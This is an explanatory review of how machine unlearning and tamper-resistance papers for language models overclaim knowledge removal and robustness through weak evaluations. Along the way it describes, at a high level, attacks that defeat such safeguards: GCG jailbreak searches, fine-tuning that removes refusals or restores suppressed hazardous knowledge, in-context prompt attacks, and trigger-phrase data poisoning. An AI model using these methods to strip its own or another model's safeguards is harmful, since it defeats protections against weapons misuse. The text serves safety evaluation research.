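# Overclaiming in machine unlearning and safeguard papers through weak evaluation

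## What unlearning and safeguard papers claim, and how they test it

Machine unlearning is a group of techniques for making a trained AI model lose part of what it learned, such as one person's private details or expert knowledge of dangerous viruses. Unlearning can serve as a safeguard, which is a change to a model meant to stop harmful use. Training a chatbot to refuse certain requests is another safeguard. Papers on unlearning and safeguards tend to use strong words, saying that a method "removes" knowledge or that a protection is "robust" or "tamper-resistant".

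Most unlearning researchers test these claims by asking the model questions about the unwanted material and checking whether its score falls. A score can fall because the knowledge is gone or because it is suppressed, meaning that it is still in the model but something keeps it from coming out. The usual tests do not distinguish the two, since both produce wrong answers. The difference matters because people can undo suppression and recover the knowledge, which is impossible if the model no longer contains it.

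### Weights, fine-tuning and the wish to delete

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. During training, an algorithm runs batches of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each one so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Nobody enters facts directly, and a fact such as an author's birthplace ends up spread over many weights that also affect other outputs, so there is no single entry to delete. Given a prompt, the model uses its weights to turn the text, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called activations, and the last layer converts these into probabilities for the next word.

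Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a small, chosen dataset. It takes little compute compared with the original training run. Developers use it to train models to refuse certain requests, and other people use it to remove those refusals.

The clean way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and retrain from scratch. The resulting model, called a retrained reference, shows how the model behaves when it has never seen the data. Retraining a large language model on request costs far too much, so unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing weights. They use a forget set, which contains the data whose influence should be removed (or questions standing in for it), and a retain set, which contains the data whose influence should be kept.

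*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, traces much of the demand for unlearning to law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, lets people ask for their personal data to be erased, and the *New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Another motive is the worry that a model's hazardous knowledge could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A clever prompt can often get past a model's refusal, but it could not extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

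Unlearning matters more once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer rely on filters on its own servers or fix the model later. Ren and colleagues suggest that a deletion law may require actual removal, while a harmful-knowledge filter may need only suppression. That seems right for a chatbot on a company's servers, but with open weights, suppression lasts only until someone undoes it.

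### Keeping score

Papers usually report a forget score, which should drop, and a score for retained ability, which should not. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is typical. It tests forgetting with biology questions from the WMDP benchmark and retained ability with part of MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Some papers then attack the model and measure again, but *TamperTest*, a framework for such attacks, points out that evaluators have traditionally measured only before and after the attack, never during it.

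Much of this literature relies on WMDP and another benchmark, TOFU. As late as December 2025, *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) treated WMDP as the specialised standard for hazardous knowledge, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) described TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing real weapons knowledge, the academics and technical consultants who wrote the questions asked about its precursors, its components and closely related topics. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever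 of A, B, C and D it rates most probable. Random guessing scores 25%, so that is the target for unlearning. A score far below 25% would suggest that the model retains some of the knowledge, since consistently avoiding the right answer requires some knowledge of which one it is.

Li and colleagues reason that models with low scores "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". This inference is reasonable for an unmodified model, since a small model that scores 26% probably never learned the virology. It is weaker for a model trained to process exactly this kind of text incorrectly, because that training could lower the score without removing the knowledge.

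*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on made-up facts, so that researchers know exactly where a model's knowledge of them came from. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, and researchers fine-tune a model on these 4,000 pairs. Fine-tuning taught Llama-2-7B the answers, raising its score on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, from 0.36 to 0.98. The task is then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and retain what it learned about the rest.

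Because fine-tuning is cheap, TOFU can afford a retrained reference, in this case the same base model fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept. For every question $q$ about a forgotten author, the evaluator computes a "truth ratio":

$$R = \frac{\text{average over wrong answers } \hat{a} \text{ of } P(\hat{a}\mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a}\mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the exponents correct for answer length. A low ratio means the model still assigns higher probability to the correct answer than to wrong ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of ratios from the unlearned model with that from the reference. Its p-value is the "forget quality", so a high value means the test found no significant difference between the two models' ratios.

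This test is better than checking whether a score fell, but it has two weaknesses. Maini and colleagues identified the first: a broken model that outputs gibberish gives right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so it can match the reference by accident. They therefore pair forget quality with "model utility", a harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, which is close to zero if any one of them is. The second weakness is that failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing similarity. Forgetting two authors gives 40 test questions, and by the test's formula the two cumulative curves must differ by about 0.30 at some point for the test to detect a difference at the usual 5% level. With twenty authors and 400 questions, a gap of 0.10 is enough.

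The TOFU paper is restrained in its claims. It tested four simple unlearning methods and reported that none worked. With two invented authors to forget, no Llama-2 model scored above 0.01 on forget quality, and with larger forget sets, the models that scored well had become useless. Forgetting invented authors also damaged answers about real ones, as one would expect if the weights do not store separate facts in separate places.

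### RMU: scrambling the activations

Li and colleagues released WMDP together with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU is designed to turn the model's activations into noise on hazardous text and leave them unchanged on other text.

It starts with two copies of the model, one of them frozen. The researcher feeds hazardous text to the working copy (for biology, the research papers behind the WMDP questions) and reads the activations at one fairly early layer. Training pushes those activations towards a random direction, scaled up to an unnatural size. In between, the researcher feeds both copies harmless text taken from Wikipedia, and training pulls the working copy's activations back to those of the frozen one. As a quantity to minimise, with $M$ for the activations at the chosen layer:

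$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{retain}}) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

The random direction is $u$, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the harmless text. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, and runs for at most a few hundred batches.

RMU does not search for the stored facts. Every later layer keeps its original weights but receives junk as input, so Ren and colleagues class RMU as a method that aims at suppression. Later re-tests largely support this classification, including the LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*.

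The first version of the method, called CUT, steered activations in a direction computed to represent a novice's understanding of the topic. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, described it as a method that "removes hazardous knowledge". Further experiments by Li and colleagues then showed that the method worked by making the activations bigger, and that a random direction did just as well as the novice one. The explanation of how the method worked changed after these experiments, but the word "removes" remained.

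RMU works as intended on the benchmark. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Accuracy also fell in neighbouring subjects. On MMLU's virology questions, which cover ordinary academic material, it dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%. The biology score of 31.2%, on 1,273 questions, is still about five standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is unclear from the score alone whether the difference comes from leftover knowledge or a quirk in how the answer options are worded.

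Li and colleagues called RMU robust because "unlearned knowledge cannot be recovered by linear probes or adversarial attacks". A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations, and theirs did only slightly better than chance. For the adversarial attack, they ran GCG, an automated search for a string of odd text that makes a model comply, on two prompts, one from biology and one from cybersecurity. GCG made the original Yi-34B, a larger model, comply within 50 search steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

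Two prompts is a small sample, though Li and colleagues called the experiment qualitative. They also tried relearning, which means fine-tuning the unlearned model to get the knowledge back. Training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the score. They put this outside their threat model, the statement of what an attacker can see and change and what resources the attacker has. They argued that a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning as the last step before serving the model.

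### TAR: rehearsing the attack

A company that publishes its weights has no such last step. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) addresses that case with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to the weights or activations.

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard that scrambles hazardous text. Then comes the rehearsal. The developer takes the current model, plays the attacker by fine-tuning it for 64 steps on hazardous data, and looks at how well the attacked version now handles such data. The developer then goes back to the model as it was before the attack and adjusts it so that the same attack would have achieved less. This repeats for 750 rounds with varied attacks, and throughout, a second term holds general ability in place:

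$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The weights are $\theta$, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms. Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ would affect the result of 64 steps of an attacker's training takes a lot of computation, so TAR approximates it. It treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, computes the correction at the shifted weights, and applies it directly to the original ones.

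Much depends on what "achieved less" means. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to have a higher prediction error after an attack, the attacker did terribly for a few steps and then recovered. A test with a very short attack would have made this safeguard look strong. They fixed the problem by pushing the attacked model towards maximum uncertainty about the next word, and that eventually held for all 64 steps.

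They then ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, by default 500 steps long, against several defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are the biology results, in percent:

| Defence | General ability, before attack | WMDP biology, before attack | WMDP biology, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

RMU's protection almost disappears under attack, while TAR's mostly holds but lowers general ability by more than twelve points. The last column is an average, though, and a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that some of their attacks succeeded against TAR, including some that used learning rates unlike those rehearsed in training and some that trained only a small number of weights.

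TAR produced a weaker result when applied to refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to draw out harmful content had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that a stated rule counts as successful) of 63.9% on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary refusal-trained model.

The revised version of the paper claims that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", and that these are the first safeguards for language models with "strong robustness against a wide variety of tampering attacks". Later re-tests address how the safeguards fared against attackers who tuned their settings.

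### What the attacker can reach

Whether a result supports a claim depends heavily on how much access the tester had to the model. At the lowest level of access, the tester only asks the model questions in the normal way. WMDP and TOFU scores come from this kind of test, so they can show at most that the model answers fewer such questions when asked this way.

An attacker using crafted prompts still has only text input, but deliberately rewords the question, sets up a role-play or runs an automated search like GCG. Customers of a hosted chatbot can do this, so it is the relevant test for a claim that such a service is safe against misuse. A paper making that claim needs to state the attack budget, meaning the number of queries, computing time or money the attacker could use. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without seeing its weights, which makes considerably stronger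 attacks possible.

After a model's weights are openly released, an attacker can fine-tune the model, edit its weights directly or alter its activations while it runs. Any claim of tamper resistance has to address all of these attacks, and fine-tuning tests cover only some of them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which tests three open-weight models, argues that people running their own copy can manipulate prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources than retraining requires.

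Resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. In a talk on TAR, Mazeika (2024) gave the example of Llama 2, whose safeguards resisted crafted prompts quite well but were removed with a couple of steps of fine-tuning, as he recalled within a week of release. A safeguard can also resist fine-tuning but fail against prompts. TAR's threat model excludes prompt attacks altogether, though anyone who has downloaded the weights can also use them.

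Removal is the most demanding claim, because knowledge that is gone from the weights should be out of reach at every level. Testing it requires attacking the weights, and critics can misread the results. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some attacks put new information into the model, so knowledge that seems recovered may have been taught by the attack.

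Overclaiming is drawing a conclusion wider than the test behind it. It applies to attackers as much as defenders, and it does not require bad faith. Li and colleagues, for example, reported in their own appendix the fine-tuning result that undercuts RMU. In the abstract, they claim only that RMU "reduces model performance on WMDP", which their data fully support. In the introduction, they claim that it "removes hazardous knowledge", with no further experiment to support the stronger claim.

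## What "unlearning", "removal" and "robustness" would have to mean

Whether a paper overclaims depends on what its claims mean. "Unlearning" has a formal definition and a much looser everyday use, and a paper can easily motivate its work with one and test the other. "Robust" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the safeguard has to withstand.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

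The formal definition is about data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set it out for language models. Let $D$ be all the training data, $F$ the forget set within it, and $R = D \setminus F$ everything else. Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the batches are random, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Write $\Theta_R$ for the random model that results from training on $R$ alone, $\Theta'$ for the model that the unlearning procedure returns, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the probability distribution over possible weights. Unlearning is exact if, for every $D$ and $F$,

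$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

Retraining from scratch meets this standard trivially. Cheaper procedures rarely do for large models, so most researchers settle for an approximate version:

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Dist measures the distance between two distributions, and $\tau$ is the largest distance that still counts as success. The distance can be between weights or between behaviours on a chosen range of prompts. TOFU's forget quality is a similar measure that compares truth ratios from the two models.

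A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about one person's data. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta' \in S] + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. Suppose $S$ contains the models that answer an exam question correctly, and 20% of retrained models do. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, between about 17% and 23% of unlearned models must answer it correctly.

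Under this definition a model can also forget too much, which is easy to overlook. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that a model retrained without the forget set may still get some of those examples right, because it generalises from the rest of its data. If the original model never memorised the forget set, the correct response to a deletion request is to do almost nothing.

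The definition also describes a procedure, which limits what anyone can learn from a finished model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training can reach practically the same weights with or without a given data point. Each training step uses an average over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can produce almost the same average, so a developer could replace every batch containing the point and end up with practically the same model. They conclude that a developer can make auditable claims only about the algorithm it ran. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes retraining-based definitions as "generally not auditable".

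Tests on a finished model are still worth running, but they can give much stronger evidence that unlearning failed than that the data left no influence. For example, recovering a private fact that appeared nowhere else in the training data is good evidence of failure, but the data may still influence the model even if a test doesn't recover the fact.

### One word for several jobs

Yoon, Jun and No want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the retraining guarantee, exact or approximate. They list five other things that papers on language models also call machine unlearning. The categories overlap, and one system can combine several of them.

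| Use of the word | What the method does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood suppression | Lowers the probability of chosen outputs | Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set |
| Representation obfuscation | Distorts activations or makes the model uncertain on chosen inputs | RMU |
| Knowledge editing | Overwrites an answer with another | Fine-tuning on invented replacement facts |
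| Refusal | Trains the model to decline | "I don't know" as the preferred answer |
| Inference-time filtering | Leaves the weights alone and controls prompts or outputs | A filter that blocks certain replies |

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that all five can be useful, but object that none of them implies that the model resembles one trained without the data. They argue that a fall in WMDP accuracy measures the suppression of a capability, because nobody has specified which part of the training data is supposed to be gone.

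Triantafillou and colleagues agree that "unlearning" covers more than one problem, but they assign the word the other way round. They call the retraining guarantee "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. Under their definition, the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained without $S^{\text{full}}$, the set of all training examples of the concept, rather than only the forget set. They illustrate this with a shape classifier and a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three examples can still recognise circles, because the training data contains plenty of others. Unlearning the concept should make the model fail on all circles and stars.

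So two position papers from the same year would give the word "unlearning", used without qualification, opposite meanings. This matters in practice because success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete list of bad examples failed catastrophically when developers had found only some of those examples.

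### When a refusal beats a model that never knew

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU of how an unlearned model can differ from one that never saw the data. One question asks for the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, and the benchmark's answer is that he is a civil engineer. A model trained without this author guesses, and its likeliest answers include dermatologist, photographer and accountant. A model unlearned with DPO, a training method that here favours refusals, tends to reply "My understanding doesn't cover that subject."

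ROUGE-L recall measures the share of the correct answer's words that each reply reproduces in the same order. The standard scoring splits the hyphenated name, so the correct answer has ten words. "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a dermatologist" matches five of them (the three parts of the name, "is" and "a") and scores 0.5, despite being wrong. The refusal matches none and scores 0. *Confess What You Know* (2026) follows the usual convention that lower is better on the forget set, so the refusal gets the better score.

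The refusal is a very poor imitation of ignorance, though. Cho and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood of each reply, which is higher for less probable text. The refusal scored 9.9 under the unlearned model and 72.0 under the retrained one, so the retrained model was about $10^{27}$ times less likely to produce it. The true answer scored 12.2 under the unlearned model and 45.8 under the retrained one. The unlearned model had learned to decline, but it still gave the true profession a higher probability than the dermatologist guess, which scored 18.0.

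*REDaCT* (2026), which works with a version of TOFU for reasoning models, found that a refusal can score 0.20 to 0.40, instead of a perfect zero, if it repeats the person's name. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) warned that a useless model can score nearly zero by producing gibberish.

The pattern also appears in averages over the benchmark. In *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, a refusal-trained model scored 0.56 on forgetting, while the retrained reference scored 0.31. On privacy, which the framework measures with attacks that infer whether a text was in the training data, the refusal-trained model scored 0.06 and the reference 1.00. Someone comparing only the forgetting scores would choose the refusal-trained model over the reference, which had never seen the data.

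### What training leaves behind besides facts

A forget set can also influence a model that can't recite any of it. Yoon and colleagues call a competence a "derived capability" if it comes at least partly from the forget set and extends beyond its examples.

In their main case, a developer trains its model, without permission, on another company's model's worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the developer's model gets better at mathematics. The other company then demands that the developer unlearn the solutions. If the developer trains its model to refuse those particular problems, the unlearning will look completely successful on an evaluation built from the same problems, but the model will keep the better reasoning that made the solutions worth taking.

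In an invented example, a model solves 60% of fresh problems, and the same model trained without the traces would solve 45%. Proper unlearning should lower the model's score to about 45%. If it still scores 60%, the traces still influence it. If it falls to 20%, the procedure has also destroyed ability that the developer acquired legitimately. Developers would like to delete the data and keep the benefit. Yoon and colleagues accept that a method that does this may be very useful, but they don't count it as unlearning.

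The same reasoning applies to data poisoning, where an attacker plants training examples to cause some later behaviour, such as a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appears. The evaluator has to test whether the trigger still produces that behaviour, because checking whether the model can repeat the planted examples doesn't show whether the attack still works.

### Removing data and preventing outputs

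In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, computer scientists and legal scholars Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing training data from suppressing outputs. They argue that neither ensures the other, so even perfect deletion of the data would not guarantee that a model stops producing the unwanted outputs.

Removal doesn't stop a model from inferring what was removed. A model retrained without one person's records may still guess their health correctly if a user supplies their address and demographics, because it may have learned from many similar people. Users can also put deleted material in the prompt and have the model reason about it.

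Their most concrete example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. The model can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse when asked for him. This shows that such outputs are possible, but not how often they occur or which other models produce them.

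Removing a concept requires deciding what counts as part of it. Removing every image of Spiderman leaves images of people in Spiderman costumes, while removing everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would damage far more than intended. Hazardous knowledge has the same problem, because the formulas for some toxic molecules follow from school chemistry. A developer who claims to have removed "the knowledge" must have drawn a boundary somewhere, and nobody can check the claim until the developer says where.

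### The case against a strict definition

Many researchers would resist limiting "unlearning" to retraining equivalence. They can argue that making a model forget how to build a weapon is unlearning in the ordinary sense, whichever documents taught it. Policy-driven methods also work without the original training data, which outside researchers usually lack. Yoon and colleagues don't dispute the value of the goal, but they reply that someone has to decide what it covers. For example, someone must decide whether forgetting bomb-making includes forgetting general chemistry, and whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The definition from Triantafillou and colleagues gives concept removal a proper reference model, which weakens the idea that concept removal can only be a matter of policy. But they concede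 that developers may be unable to list every example in $S^{\text{full}}$, and drawing up that list involves the same decisions.

For many deployments it may be enough that the model doesn't answer, and a company that needs only this can claim non-disclosure. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to search engines in 2019, when it required Google to suppress certain results in the relevant countries but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues think output suppression is often what the interested parties really want. Yoon and colleagues accept this where the whole aim is to control outputs, but they reply that non-disclosure on one set of prompts may fail on another set or after further training, and that it doesn't address derived capabilities.

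A more awkward objection is that hardly anyone can afford to test against such a definition, which may make it seem pointless. Yoon and colleagues answer that a standard remains valid even if it is expensive to test, and that researchers can use a substitute they disclose, such as a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training or a smaller retraining study.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the objection further by arguing that some methods cannot reach the target at all. Developers train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the weights. The paper considers two copies of a simple linear model that learn the same datasets in opposite orders and then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. It proves that the squared gap between their predictions eventually grows at least as fast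 as a constant multiple of $(1+\rho)^{2t}$, where $t$ is the number of unlearning steps and $\rho$ is a positive constant. The two copies therefore cannot both stay close to one retrained reference.

The same divergence appeared in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, one pass of gradient ascent cut the average log-probability of the targeted responses by 14.9 when the model had learned them in the first of four stages, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them in the last. The result covers methods that use only gradients from the forget set, not those that also use retained data, such as RMU. It is a good reason to doubt that a method like gradient ascent achieves retraining equivalence in general, but it doesn't show that the equivalence is meaningless.

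One could also object that the retrained model is the wrong thing to imitate. It may invent a profession for a real person, where a refusal would do less harm, or still answer the "forgotten" question because the same fact appears elsewhere in its data. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning was never meant to guarantee truthful answers or refusals. This is right as a point about definitions, but matching a retrained model is no use to a developer worried about bioweapons if the retrained model can still help build one. For that purpose, the relevant claim is about what the model can be made to do, and retraining equivalence is neither necessary nor sufficient.

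The mildest proposal is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided that each qualifier comes with a guarantee and matching evidence. Triantafillou and colleagues are more sceptical, because running an unlearning algorithm on one data point may change nothing, erase that point's influence, or remove a whole concept, and "data unlearning" could refer to the procedure or to any of these outcomes. Still, some qualifier seems unavoidable because the two papers use the unqualified word in conflicting ways, and the most informative qualifier would name the reference model.

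### Robust against what?

Calling a safeguard robust makes a statement about attacks, most of which nobody has tried. Written out in full, it looks something like this:

$$\text{for every attack } a \in \mathcal{A} \text{ with } \text{cost}(a) \le B: \quad H(a, \theta) \le h$$

The safeguarded model is $\theta$, the set of attacks the claim covers is $\mathcal{A}$, and the attack budget is $B$. The function $H$ measures what the attacker gets from the model, such as its WMDP accuracy after fine-tuning, and $h$ is the highest value of $H$ the developer considers acceptable. "Tamper-resistant" restricts $\mathcal{A}$ to changes in the weights or activations but does not specify $B$ or $h$.

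Leaving out any of these terms makes the claim either trivial or false. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains only one weak attack, almost any safeguard passes. If $B$ has no limit, every open-weight model fails, because an attacker could teach it the missing material. A model that produces only gibberish also satisfies the formula, so the claim needs a condition on how much of the model's ordinary ability must remain.

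The words "for every" make the claim hard to support. One successful attack within the budget is enough to refute it. Even a long list of failed attacks doesn't prove it, because real attackers choose their methods rather than drawing them at random from the evaluator's list. They also choose after the safeguard exists, so $\mathcal{A}$ should include adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence. The formula concerns the worst case, so an average over attacks, like the one reported for TAR, cannot establish the claim. The claim that TAR survives "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning" gives only part of a budget, since it omits the attacker's learning rate and data, which also affect what those steps can achieve.

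Researchers still need to name the attacker when they prove a guarantee mathematically. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, recount earlier work on SISA, a method that splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. That work showed that SISA's guarantee fails when people can see the updated model before deciding whether to request a deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen's own analysis gives the people making requests a fixed deletion budget. Triantafillou and colleagues note that some methods for erasing a concept from a model's activations have a similarly limited guarantee, which may hold only against linear classifiers.

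*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, links types of forgetting to types of attacker. According to the survey, behavioural suppression holds against attackers who see only inputs and outputs, and only under standard conditions. Weakening the knowledge in the model's internal representations makes attacks harder for people with partial access to the model, but does not rule them out.

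To test a claim of removal, the evaluator needs to run the same attack, on the same budget, against both the unlearned model and the retrained reference, or the best available substitute for that reference. A fixed threshold $h$ is the wrong comparison because the attack itself may have taught the model the material. If the unlearned model recovers the material clearly faster or more fully than the reference learns it, the unlearned model had retained something from its original training.

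## What papers and model developers report in practice

Most published evidence for unlearning is much simpler than that comparison. Yoon and colleagues looked at recent evaluations of language models and found that the most common sign of success was a model no longer correctly answering questions about the forget set. Researchers measure this by comparing the wording or meaning of the reply with the correct answer, or by checking the probability the model assigns to that answer. Without a retrained model as a reference, lower scores count as better, which favours whichever method blocks answers most reliably.

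### Benchmarks without a reference

Yoon and colleagues name two 2025 papers, by Yuan and colleagues and by Wuerkaixi and colleagues, that used TOFU but left out its comparison with a retrained model. Both teams instead judged forgetting by whether the model failed to reproduce the answers. Someone who reads that a method "was evaluated on TOFU" could easily assume that its developers had made that comparison. These two examples don't show how common the omission is.

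Other benchmarks use a retrained reference model for only part of their scoring, or have none. MUSE, which tests unlearning on BBC news articles and Harry Potter books, uses a retrained model to score privacy. It scores memorised passages and facts by plain word overlap, where lower is better. RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, has no retrained model. It includes adversarial prompts, so Yoon and colleagues treat it as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge.

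Refusing to answer is not the only way to outscore a model that never saw the data. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, present a method that trains a model to be uncertain about the forget set and repairs the damage to other abilities as it goes. They summarise each TOFU result in one number, the harmonic mean

$$\text{HM} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{U} + \dfrac{1}{1-P} + \dfrac{1}{1-R}}$$

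Here $U$ is model utility, $P$ is the probability the model gives the correct answers about forgotten authors, and $R$ is the word overlap between its replies and those answers. With two authors to forget, a small Llama model gave these results:

| Model | $U$ | $P$ | $R$ | HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.597 | 0.166 | 0.414 | 0.655 |
| BLADE | 0.599 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.808 |

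Toufikuzzaman and colleagues describe the retrained model as an upper bound, but BLADE scores higher at all three forget-set sizes. The two models are equally useful on everything outside the forget set, so BLADE's whole advantage comes from giving the correct answers less probability, and sharing fewer words with them, than the retrained model, which never learned them. The score makes sense as a measure of suppression, but it ranks the models in the wrong order for resemblance to retraining.

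They also report that BLADE sometimes answers questions about forgotten authors with gibberish. They argue that an obviously empty reply misleads people less than a plausible wrong one. That is a fair point about deployment, but the retrained model would write a fluent sentence with a wrong name, so anyone could tell the two models apart from a single reply.

The privacy results have a similar problem. They come from membership inference, which tests whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data. A strongly negative score means that the model still treats the forgotten text as familiar, and the retrained reference model scores zero. BLADE scored between 50 and 88, while a rival method called PDU scored 4.9 with ten authors to forget. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that high positive scores nominally indicate too much unlearning, but argue that BLADE's good performance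 on retained data shows that the forgetting was clean. This doesn't follow, because performance on the retain set is little evidence of how the model treats the forget set. If a model treats a text as far less familiar than unseen text, an attacker can use that difference to infer that somebody tried to remove it.

### Two prompts and forty questions

In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) pursue the stricter goal of matching a retrained model and criticise methods that aim for refusals or uniform uncertainty. Their method, EASE, leaves the main model's weights unchanged and runs two small assistant models beside it. One is trained on the forget set and similar retained material, and EASE subtracts its scores for each possible next word from the main model's. The other is trained only on the similar retained material, and EASE adds its scores back to preserve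 related knowledge.

To test robustness, they ran two prompt attacks on the 40 TOFU questions about two forgotten authors. Both attacks give the model true facts about the author, either in the prompt itself or in an earlier turn of the conversation, before asking for another fact. The table shows the word overlap between replies and correct answers for some models. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and ULD is an earlier method that also subtracts an assistant's scores.

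| Model | Facts in the prompt | Facts in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Retrained reference | 0.411 | 0.429 |
| GradDiff | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| ULD | 0.268 | 0.267 |
| EASE | 0.238 | 0.251 |

Cong and colleagues treat lower attack scores as better, so they call EASE the most robust method and describe GradDiff as substantially leakier. But the goal they set in the same paper is to match the retrained reference, and GradDiff comes closer to it. GradDiff scores within 0.03 of the reference on one attack and within 0.001 on the other, while EASE overshoots by about 0.17. GradDiff is also closer on their measure of copied four-word sequences.

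Cong and colleagues have better evidence for their main claim elsewhere. On a forget set of ten authors, they compared the distribution of truth ratios in each unlearned model with that in the retrained model. The divergence was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD and 0.268 for SimNPO, another common method. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, as they note, and GradDiff wasn't included, but this is the right kind of test for a method that aims to imitate retraining.

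In their conclusion, Cong and colleagues list adversarial robustness among EASE's strengths. The evidence for this is weak, consisting of two fixed prompt templates and questions about two invented people. Neither attack involves the weights, and someone with the model's files could run it without the assistants. Cong and colleagues are much more careful in their limitations section, where they write that they do not claim EASE removes information from the parameters and that it offers no formal privacy guarantee against adversarial probing.

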